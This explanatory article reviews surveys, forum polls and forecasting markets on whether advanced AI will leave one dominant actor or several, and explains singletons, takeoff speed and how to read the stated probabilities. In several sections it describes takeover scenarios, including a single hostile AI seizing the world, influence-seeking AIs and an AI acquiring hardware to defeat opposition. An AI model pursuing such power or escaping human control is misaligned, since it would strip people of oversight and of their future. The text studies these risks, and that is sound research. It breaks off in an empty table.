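# Surveys on whether advanced AI will leave one dominant actor or several

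## What do "unipolar" and "multipolar" mean, and why do surveys ask about them?

People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort possible futures by how many actors end up with real power. In a unipolar outcome, one actor, whether an AI system, a company, a state or a coalition, holds more power than all others combined and keeps it. In a multipolar outcome, several actors with advanced AI remain and none can dictate to the rest. Most writing on which is more likely consists of argument, but since 2020 a few researchers and forum users have surveyed AI researchers, specialists in AI safety (the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) and readers of online forums. The survey questions differ, largely in the terms they use.

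### Singletons and decisive strategic advantages

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can put down any internal or external threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

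Under this definition, a singleton need not involve AI. A friendly superintelligent machine could be one, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that spreads until everyone finds it worthwhile to obey and enforce it. A singleton can also contain many groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. If the world's states founded a strong world government by treaty, they would create a singleton without any AI taking over, and a hundred AI companies could still compete under it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because the largest units of human organisation have kept growing, from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. He gave no date, so a very long multipolar period could come first.

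Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The term describes an actor's position rather than a world order, and the actor may leave the advantage unused. The closest historical case, though a rough one, is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have been able to stop every other country from building a bomb. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, the United States did not strike, and no singleton formed.

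Cost is one reason for such restraint, and conspirators' fear of each other is another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. Bostrom argued that this fear would not restrain an AI that acts as a single agent, so an AI with a decisive advantage might be more likely to use it than a government would.

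Great superiority may still fall short of a decisive advantage. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis on whether the United States should race China to advanced AI, Mateusz points to the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against much weaker opponents. He also cites North Sentinel, an island whose few inhabitants have violently resisted contact with only stone-age tools. The wars are better evidence than the island, since industrial countries have little to gain there, as Mateusz partly concedes. A state with more power than all others combined would make the world unipolar as defined above, but it might still be unable to rule everyone else.

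Two further ambiguities affect how people answer. First, "one dominant actor" can mean a system, a company or a country. Thousands of AI systems might all belong to one company, and one company's model might serve a dozen rival states. Second, definitions of "multipolar" differ. *Superintelligence 17*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. That definition includes a world ruined by war where nobody is left who could dominate it, which the stricter definition excludes. Someone who answers "no" to a question about a single winner may therefore not be predicting several.

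### Takeoff and its two measures

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Surveys often ask about its speed, which Bostrom and others have argued affects how many actors end up dominant. The surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the starting point, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

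Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they take. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives his three classes as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. People who use only two classes usually take "fast" to mean hours to months and "slow" to mean years to decades. Takeoff is hard to time because people disagree about when a machine has reached human level and when it has gone far beyond it. Vincent Müller and Bostrom dealt with this by asking about two fixed periods in an expert survey of 2012 and 2013, now online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They told respondents to assume that HLMI exists and asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years.

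In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measure of takeoff speed that doesn't require defining human-level AI. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The word "slow" is misleading, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% takes more than two decades to double.

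AI Impacts checked Christiano's ratio against estimates of gross world product going far back into prehistory and found two apparent cases of growth faster than "slow". In one, output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The other was a doubling between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for that period are sparse. On this evidence, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be very unusual but not entirely unprecedented.

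The same events can count as a slow takeoff by one measure and a fast one by the other. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, describes an economy in which AI drives one part but not the rest. Suppose the AI part is a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, and in the fourth it more than quintuples. The takeoff is gradual in technology, since AI grows at a constant rate throughout, but it is fast by Christiano's test because world output doubles within a year before it has ever taken four years to double. The test can also miss a takeoff altogether if an AI system seizes control, or destroys its makers, before it has much effect on output.

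An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. It is one way a fast takeoff might happen. Bostrom's simplest model treats the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. If the AI supplies all the effort, so that effort equals its intelligence *I*, and the difficulty stays at a constant *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k* and intelligence grows exponentially. If *k* is large enough, the takeoff takes decades despite this feedback. If difficulty rises as the AI improves, growth can be slower than exponential. So a respondent can accept the feedback argument without predicting a fast takeoff, let alone a single winner.

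### Why the number of actors matters

Whether advanced AI leaves one dominant actor or several affects which failures to prepare for. The danger with a single dominant actor, or singleton, is that it might be a bad one. Bostrom notes that when one state goes wrong, others can overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, but a bad singleton would have no such neighbours. With many independent powers, the dangers are arms races and other problems that no one can solve for everybody. The number of dominant actors also affects whether a lead is worth racing for. Some American advocates of a race with China assume that the winner will gain something close to a decisive strategic advantage. If that is false, Mateusz argues, both countries could end up in a standoff like the nuclear one, with more destructive weapons and neither able to prevail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and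 Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, by picking plausible and serious futures and preparing for them without waiting for agreement on probabilities.

### How to read a stated probability

The percentages in these surveys are beliefs, since there is no record of past AI takeoffs from which to calculate a frequency. Their meaning depends on how the surveyors asked for them and combined the answers.

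The meaning of a survey answer depends on whether the question was conditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and a 30% chance that, if it does, a single AI system will have taken over. The chance of both is 3%. The respondent's overall probability of a single dominant system also depends on how likely they think that outcome is if there is no catastrophe. If they put that at 20%, the total is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 21%. The 30% is not the overall probability of a single dominant AI, and it isn't enough on its own to calculate it.

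The condition itself may be broader than it looks. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about existential catastrophes (events that destroy humanity or its long-term potential) that different decisions about AI could have avoided. A reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it. The surveyors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. Conditional questions are still useful. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance, and they want forecasters to estimate how the odds change under different choices.

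The choice of average also affects the reported result. If five people answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 80%, the median, or middle answer, is 10%, but the mean is about 23% because one person pulls it up. The interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is 15 points (from 5% to 20%). If the 80% were 25% instead, the mean would fall to about 12%, while the median and interquartile range would stay the same. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent, but it doesn't show a convinced minority.

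When respondents divide 100% among several scenarios, the median answers may not add up to 100%. For example, if three people each put 80% on a different one of three scenarios and 10% on each of the others, every scenario has a median of 10%, and the medians add up to only 30%. The means are about 33% each and add up to 100%. Low medians for every scenario may therefore reflect strong but conflicting opinions.

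The interquartile range can also miss disagreement when respondents are divided. A footnote in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes an extreme case in which respondents split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. The mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the answers from their mean, is about 28 points for every option. But five-sixths of the answers for each option are zero, so the 25th and 75th percentiles are both zero, and the interquartile range is too. A narrow range shows only that the middle half of the answers are close together.

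Some surveyors instead ask respondents to rate the likelihood of each option separately, without requiring the scores to add up to 100%. A respondent may then rate one dominant actor at 60 and several persisting powers at 70. These scores would be incoherent as probabilities because the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so they show little more than which option the respondent finds more plausible. Dividing each score by their total gives 46% and 54%, but the respondent never gave those estimates.

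Verbal scales need the most care. Respondents tick "unlikely" or "very likely", and the surveyors assign each phrase a number to compute averages. One person may call a 30% chance "unlikely" and another a 5% chance, but both receive the same score. The distortion is worst at the ends of the scale. If "very unlikely" counts as 10%, someone who believes the chance is one in a thousand is counted in the average at a hundred times that. Rankings and shifts between groups are distorted less than the percentages.

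The main sources of opinion on dominance and takeoff collected these kinds of answer:

- Forum polls: a percentage on each question from whichever readers chose to respond.
- Open forecasting questions: estimates that participants can revise as events unfold.
- The 2021 survey of AI safety researchers: conditional probabilities for five catastrophe scenarios and an "other" option.
- The 2022 survey of AI scenarios: likelihood ratings for different ways the future could go, including concentrated control.
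- Müller and Bostrom's survey: conditional probabilities of superintelligence within 2 and 30 years of HLMI.
- The surveys of AI authors: verbal likelihoods for the argument that an intelligence explosion will occur.

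## What have forum polls and open forecasting questions found?

Forum readers and amateur forecasters have answered some of the most direct questions about dominance, and their figures range from 3% to 64%. Respondents to these polls were self-selected, so each figure describes people interested enough in the subject to answer.

### The LessWrong poll of November 2020

In November 2020, *AGI Predictions* (2020) asked members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, to assign probabilities to questions on which they seemed to disagree. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a unified system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. One question was "Will a single AGI or AGI project achieve a decisive strategic advantage?", which used "decisive strategic advantage" in Bostrom's sense.

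By January 2021 the average answer was 62%, from 86 people. The figure is preserved in *Updated polymarket & elicit fetchers* (NunoSempere, 2021), a set of changes to software that copied forecasts from many sites into one database. For each question, the database holds only a single percentage and the numbers of forecasts and forecasters, which isn't enough to recover the distribution of answers. The 86 people may have clustered around 60%, or half may have answered 95% and the other half 30%. In December 2021, a reader reviewing Ought's *Embedded Interactive Predictions on LessWrong*, the post that launched the tool, noted that the site where people could look up the predictions was down.

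Ought, a research organisation, had built the tool with LessWrong. Each question appeared in the post as a small clickable bar. Readers clicked on a point to record their probability, clicked on another point to change it, and clicked on the same point again to remove it. Hovering over the bar showed the earlier predictions and the names of the people who had made them. Ought hoped the bars would make readers stop and think about how far they agreed with a post.

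The visible names are a drawback for polling. One commenter on *AGI Predictions* suggested hiding the votes until a reader had voted, since seeing who had voted for what could sway people heavily. Another wrote that "this time" they had tried not to move too far towards other people's predictions, which suggests they had done so before. If readers followed each other or a few respected names, the 86 answers contain less information than 86 independent opinions would, and the average could be too high or too low.

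The 86 people made 115 forecasts, so some answered more than once, which may have skewed the 62% average. On an unrelated question, a reader noticed that four successive guesses by one user had all stayed in the list, and wondered whether they would skew the average. If the 62% is a plain average of all 115 forecasts, counting only one per person would give between 49% (if the 29 extra forecasts were all 100%) and 82% (if they were all 0%). The real distortion is probably much smaller.

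Respondents also answered quickly. One, challenged about two estimates on AI catastrophe, replied that the judgements had been quick and intuitive and could easily contain a silly mistake. Another gave 41% by intuition for one question but calculated that three of their other answers implied 48%. NunoSempere ranked the tool near the bottom of the forecasting sites for quality.

### What the 62% covers

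The 62% can't be read as the chance of a unipolar future, because some multipolar outcomes would count as a yes and some unipolar ones as a no. The winner only has to gain the advantage. If it then left the advantage unused, as the United States arguably did in the late 1940s, the world could stay multipolar. A world government founded by treaty would be a singleton but would count as a no. A yes also covers both an AI that nobody controls and a company or government project that controls its AI.

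The question also didn't ask respondents to assume that AGI would be built, so anyone who doubted that it would be had to lower their answer. In the same set of questions, respondents gave an average probability of 12% to an existential catastrophe before anyone builds AGI. Excluding those cases would raise the 62% to about 70% (0.62 divided by 0.88), if the people who answered the two questions had similar views.

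The post defined AGI as a unified system, which may have steered people towards scenarios involving a single system. One reader listed disasters that did not seem to fit, including harm from many AIs at once and an economy run by advanced AIs that pollutes the planet until people die out, and asked whether the post's question on catastrophe excluded them. Respondents who mainly feared futures like these had few ways to say so in the poll.

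In a companion question on whether there would be an arms race before AGI, 91 people gave an average probability of 76%. An arms race meant that, two years before superintelligent AGI, at least two companies, projects or countries would be at the cutting edge, within two years of each other's technology, and competing rather than collaborating.

Someone who gives the average answers, 75.5% to a race and 61.6% to a decisive advantage, must give at least 37% to both happening (75.5 + 61.6 − 100) to be consistent. So the typical view on LessWrong in 2020 gave substantial probability to several rivals at the start and one winner at the end. The generous two-year margin for a race makes that combination more plausible. A project 18 months ahead of its nearest rival would count as being in a race, but in a takeoff that lasts weeks it would finish before the rival had begun. A forecast of close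 competition before AGI is therefore weak evidence for a multipolar world afterwards.

### A vote on importance

A later LessWrong poll let readers vote up or down on variables that might matter for AI strategy. One was whether one organisation (unipolar) or many (multipolar) would privately control transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

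The entry listed several complications. All the organisations might sit inside one political bloc, such as the United States, or be spread over several. Humans might form a single faction while their AIs split into camps, or vice versa. The world might also pass from one type to the other, in which case the question should be about the crucial period. The person who posted the entry argued that the answer matters for both governance and technical safety work, since an AI that is good at bargaining is more valuable in a world with many powers.

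Some readers voted the entry down, which surprised its author, who had thought its importance uncontroversial. The author guessed that people who work on safety may want to reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an AI that does what its makers intend, and that this work looks much the same whether there will be one AI developer or ten. After someone gave the entry a strong upvote, the author concluded that it was just controversial.

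These votes aren't evidence of which outcome is likelier. A reader who is 95% sure that there will be a single winner, or that there won't, might vote the variable down because its outcome seems nearly certain. The votes do show that some members doubted the question deserved much attention, in a community that had just given a decisive advantage a 62% probability.

### The EA Forum poll of June 2026

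The next forum poll on the subject was about the consequences of a multipolar world. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) put seven statements to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. They work at CaML, an AI alignment research group, and wanted to know where the community stood before deciding what to work on. One statement was "Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved". The idea is that rivals will sacrifice whatever doesn't help them compete, including most of what makes the future good.

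Readers placed themselves on a scale from 100% disagree to 100% agree. Tidmarsh explained in the comments that "will" was meant literally, so 100% agreement means certainty and 30% disagreement means "probably not". If the scale is even, its midpoint is a probability of 50% and "30% disagree" is about 35%. Not everyone used the scale that way. Dawn Drescher voted 100% agree but noted that "will" implied a higher probability than she gave to the outcome she had in mind, futures with vast amounts of suffering. She thought such futures so much worse than a 90% loss that even the maximum vote felt like an understatement. Her vote combined how likely the outcome was with how bad it would be, so an average across voters would also mix the two.

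Eight respondents commented on this statement. Max Clarke strongly agreed. Paolo Bova also leaned that way, citing game-theoretic models of technology races in which competitors cut corners on safety and lose most of the future's value, at least in the worst cases. He added that a single power could also lose most of the value by locking in its mistakes. In his view, the multipolar case differs because rivals race to the bottom even when they would bear much of the damage themselves. He thought governments might escape this by setting up ways to verify each other's conduct, and AI systems might find their own ways to coordinate, though he expected AIs to do worse than governments by default.

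Ozzie Gooen thought that halfway-reasonable powers could have smart AIs negotiate for them. He still expected humanity to end up with a future worth a tenth or less of his ideal one, but he blamed people's values, not the number of powers. His comment shows why the phrase "that would otherwise be preserved" matters. Someone pessimistic about the future can disagree with the statement if they expect a unipolar world to be equally disappointing. Another respondent objected that "will" is stronger than "could", since bad multipolar outcomes are not inevitable, and one said she didn't know enough to answer.

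The last two of the eight doubted that a multipolar world would last. One expected something like Consensus-1, an AI that rival American and Chinese systems design together in the scenario *AI 2027*, instead of a world that "KEEPS being multipolar". The other, posting as Zoe L, thought a multipolar world with fierce competition was quite likely in the short term, but expected either a dominant winner or more cooperation in the long run. She averaged the two predictions into one vote and slightly disagreed with the statement.

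Averaging was reasonable because the form allowed her only one answer, but the resulting number describes neither period. Somebody who thinks competition will be mildly harmful at all times could cast the same vote. She also argued that the early period is worth studying even if it doesn't last, because the strongest AI company at first may not win in the end. Others can gang up on it, or laws and institutions can put it at a disadvantage. Her view of the early period matches the LessWrong answers of 2020, but she leaves the final outcome more open.

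### Three open forecasting questions

The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold have both hosted questions about whether advanced AI will leave one dominant actor. On Metaculus, participants enter probabilities, and the site displays the median as the community forecast. On Manifold, they bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability.

Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* opened in November 2023, with a multipolar world as the stated alternative. Copies stored between October 2024 and February 2025 show a community median of 50% from 54 forecasters, with the middle half of forecasts running from 17% to 74%. That 57-point range is wider than the roughly 50 points expected if everyone had picked a number between 0 and 100 at random. The wide spread suggests that many forecasters were fairly confident and disagreed with each other, rather than that each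 was unsure.

By November 2025 the figure had fallen to 33%, with 59 forecasters, only five more than before, according to Metaculus. This large fall may reflect a real shift of opinion during 2025, but a few forecasters could also have caused it. When few forecasts lie near the middle, a handful of new or revised ones can move the median a long way, and Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight.

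A narrower question, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024), received far lower estimates. In October 2024, when 32 people had answered, the median was 7% and the mean 14%, which indicates that a minority gave much higher estimates. The median was 3% in July 2025 and 6% that November. These changes are hard to interpret because the middle half of the forecasts runs from 1% to 14%.

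| Question | Date | Figure | Middle half of forecasts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton after transformative AI (Metaculus) | October 2024 to February 2025 | 50% | 17% to 74% | 54 |
| Singleton after transformative AI (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 33% | – | 59 |
| One AI company dominates the economy (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 7% | – | 32 |
| One AI company dominates the economy (Metaculus) | December 2024 | 7% | 2% to 16% | 54 |
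| One AI company dominates the economy (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 3% | 1% to 14% | 58 |
| One AI company dominates the economy (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 6% | – | – |
| One superintelligence outgrows any government (Manifold) | April and December 2025 | 64% | – | 18 |

The company question is one of 33 in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series in which the community tried to work out what the world might look like five years after AGI, including how AI companies would share power with everyone else. The question's figure depends on the rules of the series. Unless a question states otherwise, forecasters are to assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. This excludes the future in which one AI takes over and kills everyone, which for some people is the main unipolar scenario. The company question also would not count a state that dominates by using AI, or an AI that no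 company controls.

Forecasters in the series also seem to expect a fairly recognisable world after AGI. *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 6% from 59 forecasters by November 2025. In October 2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast from 35 people of 7.4% annual world economic growth five years after AGI. At that rate, output would double in a little under ten years, which is fast by historical standards but far from an economy that one firm could take over in a few years. The low figure for a dominant company is consistent with these answers, and people who expect a more violent transition would probably reject all of them.

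The third question, Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, had the highest figure, at 64% in December 2025. It resolves yes only if a single superintelligence exists alone for long enough to become more powerful than any one government. Jacy Anthis, whose published list of predictions was the source of the question, explained in the comments that the first superintelligence must outgrow every government before a second one appears. The question resolves no if several superintelligences exist and none has become a singleton in this sense.

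That is easier to meet than a unipolar outcome, since an AI could be stronger than the United States but weaker than the United States and China together. One commenter also questioned what Anthis counted as a superintelligence, arguing that different systems might each be superhuman in different fields, so several could exist before any was general enough to dominate. Anthis replied that superintelligence has to be general, because otherwise current systems that excel at one task would qualify, but agreed that specialisation affects the odds.

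Only 18 people had traded in the market, for a total of 321 units of play money, at a time when Manifold gave each new user 1,000 units. Manifold had displayed the same price and the same total in April 2025, so nobody had traded for eight months and the 64% was simply the price left by the last trade.

### Why these questions work as opinion polls

Forecasting sites are well regarded because they reward accuracy. A participant who says 70% when they believe 40% will, on average, lose points or money once the answer is known. The incentive only works if the question gets a clear answer soon enough to matter.

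The most obvious obstacle is how late the questions resolve. The singleton question is due to resolve in 2050 and the Manifold market in 2300. If a trader is 90% sure of a single superintelligence and buys at 64%, the expected payoff is about 1.4 times the stake, or a return of 0.12% a year over 274 years. A trader who disagrees with the price therefore has almost no reason to correct it unless they can sell soon, and a market without trades has no buyers. The creator of *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a larger Manifold market on AI futures that closes in 2150, also said that even 2050 is too late for people betting for profit.

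The company question is due to resolve earlier, on 1 January 2036, but that may be too soon, because the question concerns a point five years after an event that has not happened. In October 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030. If that system's arrival is the event in question, the median forecast puts the five-year mark in November 2035, and the mark is about as likely as not to fall after the scheduled resolution.

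Someone will then have to judge whether the condition holds. The Manifold market depends on its creator's judgement, with clarifications from Anthis about what the original prediction meant. No instrument measures whether an AI is more powerful than a government, and a firm can "dominate" an economy by revenue, profit or its hold over other firms. Forecasters who expect a disputed ruling may be predicting how the judge will decide.

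Takeover questions have a further problem. Bettors who think a hostile AI would destroy the platform can get paid only if that doesn't happen, so they should buy "no" however likely they think a takeover is. If participants cared about winning, this would push the figures down. The price of 64% on Manifold suggests that traders there were stating a belief rather than trying to win.

Even a clear resolution of the singleton question would be weak evidence about which forecaster was better. If it resolves as yes in 2050, someone who had said 64% would have given that result about twice the probability that someone who had said 33% did. If it resolves as no, the person who had said 33% would have a similar advantage. Platforms establish who is good at forecasting over many questions, and there will only be one transition to advanced AI.

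So these numbers are the opinions of people who care about the subject, and they have some value as that. Metaculus publishes the range of the middle half of forecasts along with the median, which gives some idea of how much its participants disagree. But its reputation for accuracy comes from questions that have resolved, and nobody has yet been able to check whether that accuracy extends to a question like this one.

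## How likely did AI safety researchers in 2021 think a takeover by a single AI system was?

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). Unlike forum polls and open forecasting questions, which anyone can answer, the survey went only to people they had chosen. Some worked independently and others at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the funder Open Philanthropy. The summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came out in June 2021, but the answers are a few months older than the LessWrong poll. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists only one other survey of safety and governance specialists, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran in May 2021.

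Most respondents worked on AI safety, so their overall level of concern is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. They are better placed to judge which kind of catastrophe is most likely, which was the survey's main question. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then assign a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios". The median probability for a takeover by a single hostile AI was between 10% and 12.5%.

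### What the single-AI scenario required

The surveyors called this scenario "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book. In their description, one AI system whose goals are "hostile to humanity" rapidly gains enough ability to take over the whole world, and the future that follows holds almost nothing people care about. A respondent who gave the scenario 10% was therefore giving a 10% chance to one system, fast growth and hostile goals all occurring together.

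If any one of these conditions fails, the future looks quite different. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has imagined several systems becoming superintelligent over a few months, slowly enough for the new abilities to spread among them, and then agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors. The change in that story is fast and the AIs are hostile, but several of them win. Daniel Kokotajlo, another writer on AI scenarios, has described a gradual takeoff in which AIs work throughout the economy until one of them buys more hardware, puts more effort into improving itself and pulls far enough ahead to defeat all opposition. Respondents who found Kokotajlo's scenario likely had to put it under "other" or stretch one of the named scenarios to fit. The answers for "Superintelligence", read strictly, are therefore a minimum for the probability that a catastrophe leaves one AI in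 charge.

Respondents may not have taken this scenario to mean only a takeover by a single AI system. It was named after Bostrom's book, which contains many scenarios, and the surveyors later thought the name had probably been a mistake. Scott Alexander's summary of the survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, describes the scenario as ending with "one (or a few)" superintelligent AIs. Respondents who remembered it that way would have included some futures with several dominant systems.

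The other four scenarios were:

- *What failure looks like*, part 2 (from an essay by Paul Christiano): training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, so that humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
- *What failure looks like*, part 1: many AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
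- War: humans deliberately fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI.
- Misuse: one or more actors intentionally use AI to cause a catastrophe, other than in such a war.

Both of Christiano's scenarios involve many AI systems, and a war needs at least two sides. Misuse could leave one dominant actor or several. One of Alexander's examples is a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent and entrench itself forever, which might be unipolar if it ruled the world. A scenario that starts with many actors can also end with one, since a war can have one victor and influence-seeking AIs might fight until one remains. Adding up the answers for the many-actor scenarios would therefore not give the probability of a multipolar outcome.

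### What the respondents answered

| Scenario | Who brings about the catastrophe | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system | 10% to 12.5% | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Many AI systems | 10% to 12.5% | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Many AI systems | 10% to 12.5% | 18% |
| War | Humans on opposing sides | 10% to 12.5% | 15% to 18% |
| Misuse | One or more human actors | 10% to 12.5% | 15% to 18% |
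| Other scenarios | Not specified | 20% | 25% |

On average, respondents gave a probability of 16% to takeover by a single AI and a combined 34% to Christiano's two scenarios, which involve many systems. The single-AI scenario therefore received about a third of the total probability given to the three scenarios. The median respondent gave the three scenarios a combined probability of 50%.

The averages are close together because respondents favoured different scenarios, not because they had no opinion. Every named scenario has a mean within two points of 17%, which is about what each would get from someone who split 100% equally among the six options. But of the 75 respondents, 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three. About half gave 5% or less to at least two scenarios. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it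 70% or more.

"Superintelligence" has the narrowest interquartile range of the six options, at 15 points; the widest is 31 points. The middle half of answers fell between 5% and 20%, so a quarter of respondents thought a single hostile AI would account for at most 5% of AI catastrophes. A few people gave much higher figures. Answers were on average 13 points from the mean, which is a lot for a mean of 16%.

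Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as sure as one is of the odds for a fair die). The surveyors had asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which may be why the means in the table add up to slightly more than 100%.

Bensinger asked whether the respondents formed two camps, one worried about AI takeover and the other about human conflict. Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some of the scenarios, though they could have been stronger without the one-hour rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical people worried more about AIs with the wrong goals. Alexander, who found the graphs hard to read, put the difference at something like 10% versus 15%.

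"Other scenarios" had the highest median of any option. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. At least a few were variations on "Superintelligence" or on Christiano's scenarios, so part of the 25% mean for "other" may be for single-AI takeovers that didn't fit the surveyors' description.

### Why most respondents had lowered their estimate

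Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. The surveyors warned against reading this as a loss of faith in fast takeoff, because respondents might have come to think that other disasters were relatively more likely to happen first. For example, if a war destroyed civilisation in 2040, an AI could not seize power in 2060, however plausible that would otherwise have been.

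The single-AI scenario's share of the danger can also fall because the total danger has grown. Suppose that in 2015 a researcher gave 8% to a catastrophe caused by a single hostile AI and 2% to all other AI catastrophes, so the single AI accounted for 80% of the danger. By 2020 she has read Christiano and others, and she raises the other catastrophes to 24%. She still gives the single AI 8%, but that is now only a quarter of the danger. This probably happened to many respondents, since the surveyors say almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. People who entered the field when Bostrom's scenario was nearly the only one in circulation had little choice but to give it a high share at first.

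The 69% figure also depends on people correctly remembering what they used to believe. It is decent evidence that their worries had diversified, but weak evidence of their views on takeoff. Even researchers who did doubt a fast takeoff could still have expected a single winner.

The field was still divided a few years later. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 summary of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, reports that many of them held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected.

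### Disputes over what counts as a catastrophe

Readers disputed what these percentages were shares of. The surveyors' definition was broad enough to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. A respondent posting as DanielFilan said he remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. The surveyors replied that most participants had probably not thought of them and that the results were probably not much distorted, but they accepted that his comment showed the problem was real.

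Another reader thought the definition was bad because it combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. The surveyors answered that in both cases humanity could have escaped by choosing differently. The reader replied that a combined figure gives no guidance on what to do, because the remedy might be to stop research if the danger is too much AI, but to fund more of it if the danger is too little. The surveyors agreed. They had wanted to know what researchers thought the cause was, assuming something had gone wrong, and left remedies to other surveys.

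That is a fair defence of the survey's purpose, but the broad definition still affects the percentages. A respondent might give 3% to a catastrophe caused by a single hostile AI, 17% to other catastrophes caused by AI, and 10% to wars that a good AI would have prevented. Under the broad definition, the total is 30% and the single AI's share is 10%. If the wars don't count, the total is 20% and the share is 15%. DanielFilan's uncertainty could therefore have changed the respondent's answer by half, even if their expectations stayed the same.

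The scenarios also overlap. The surveyors excluded some double counting, for example between misuse and war, but an AI-driven war during which one system seizes control fits two scenarios. In 2023 Maxime Riché, commenting on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, tried to use the shares to set priorities and concluded that work on cooperation was only about half as important as work on hard alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the answers could support this, because the scenarios overlapped, the respondents were uncertain, and better cooperation might prevent both wars and AI takeovers. Riché replied that the overlap between the AI takeover scenarios and the human ones did not look large, and that uncertain estimates were still better than none.

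### From a share of catastrophes to an overall probability

Multiplying the single-AI scenario's share by the probability of an AI catastrophe gives the scenario's overall probability. One possible estimate of the probability of a catastrophe comes from Bensinger's survey, which he sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI; 44 answered. He asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. (A companion question, about harm from too little technical safety research, had a median of 20%.) Multiplying 30% by the median share of 10% to 12.5% gives 3% to 3.75%.

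This figure is rough, and other reasonable inputs would change it considerably. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked respondents for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was about 10% and the mean was 23%, with answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%.

| Inputs | Catastrophe | Single AI's share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
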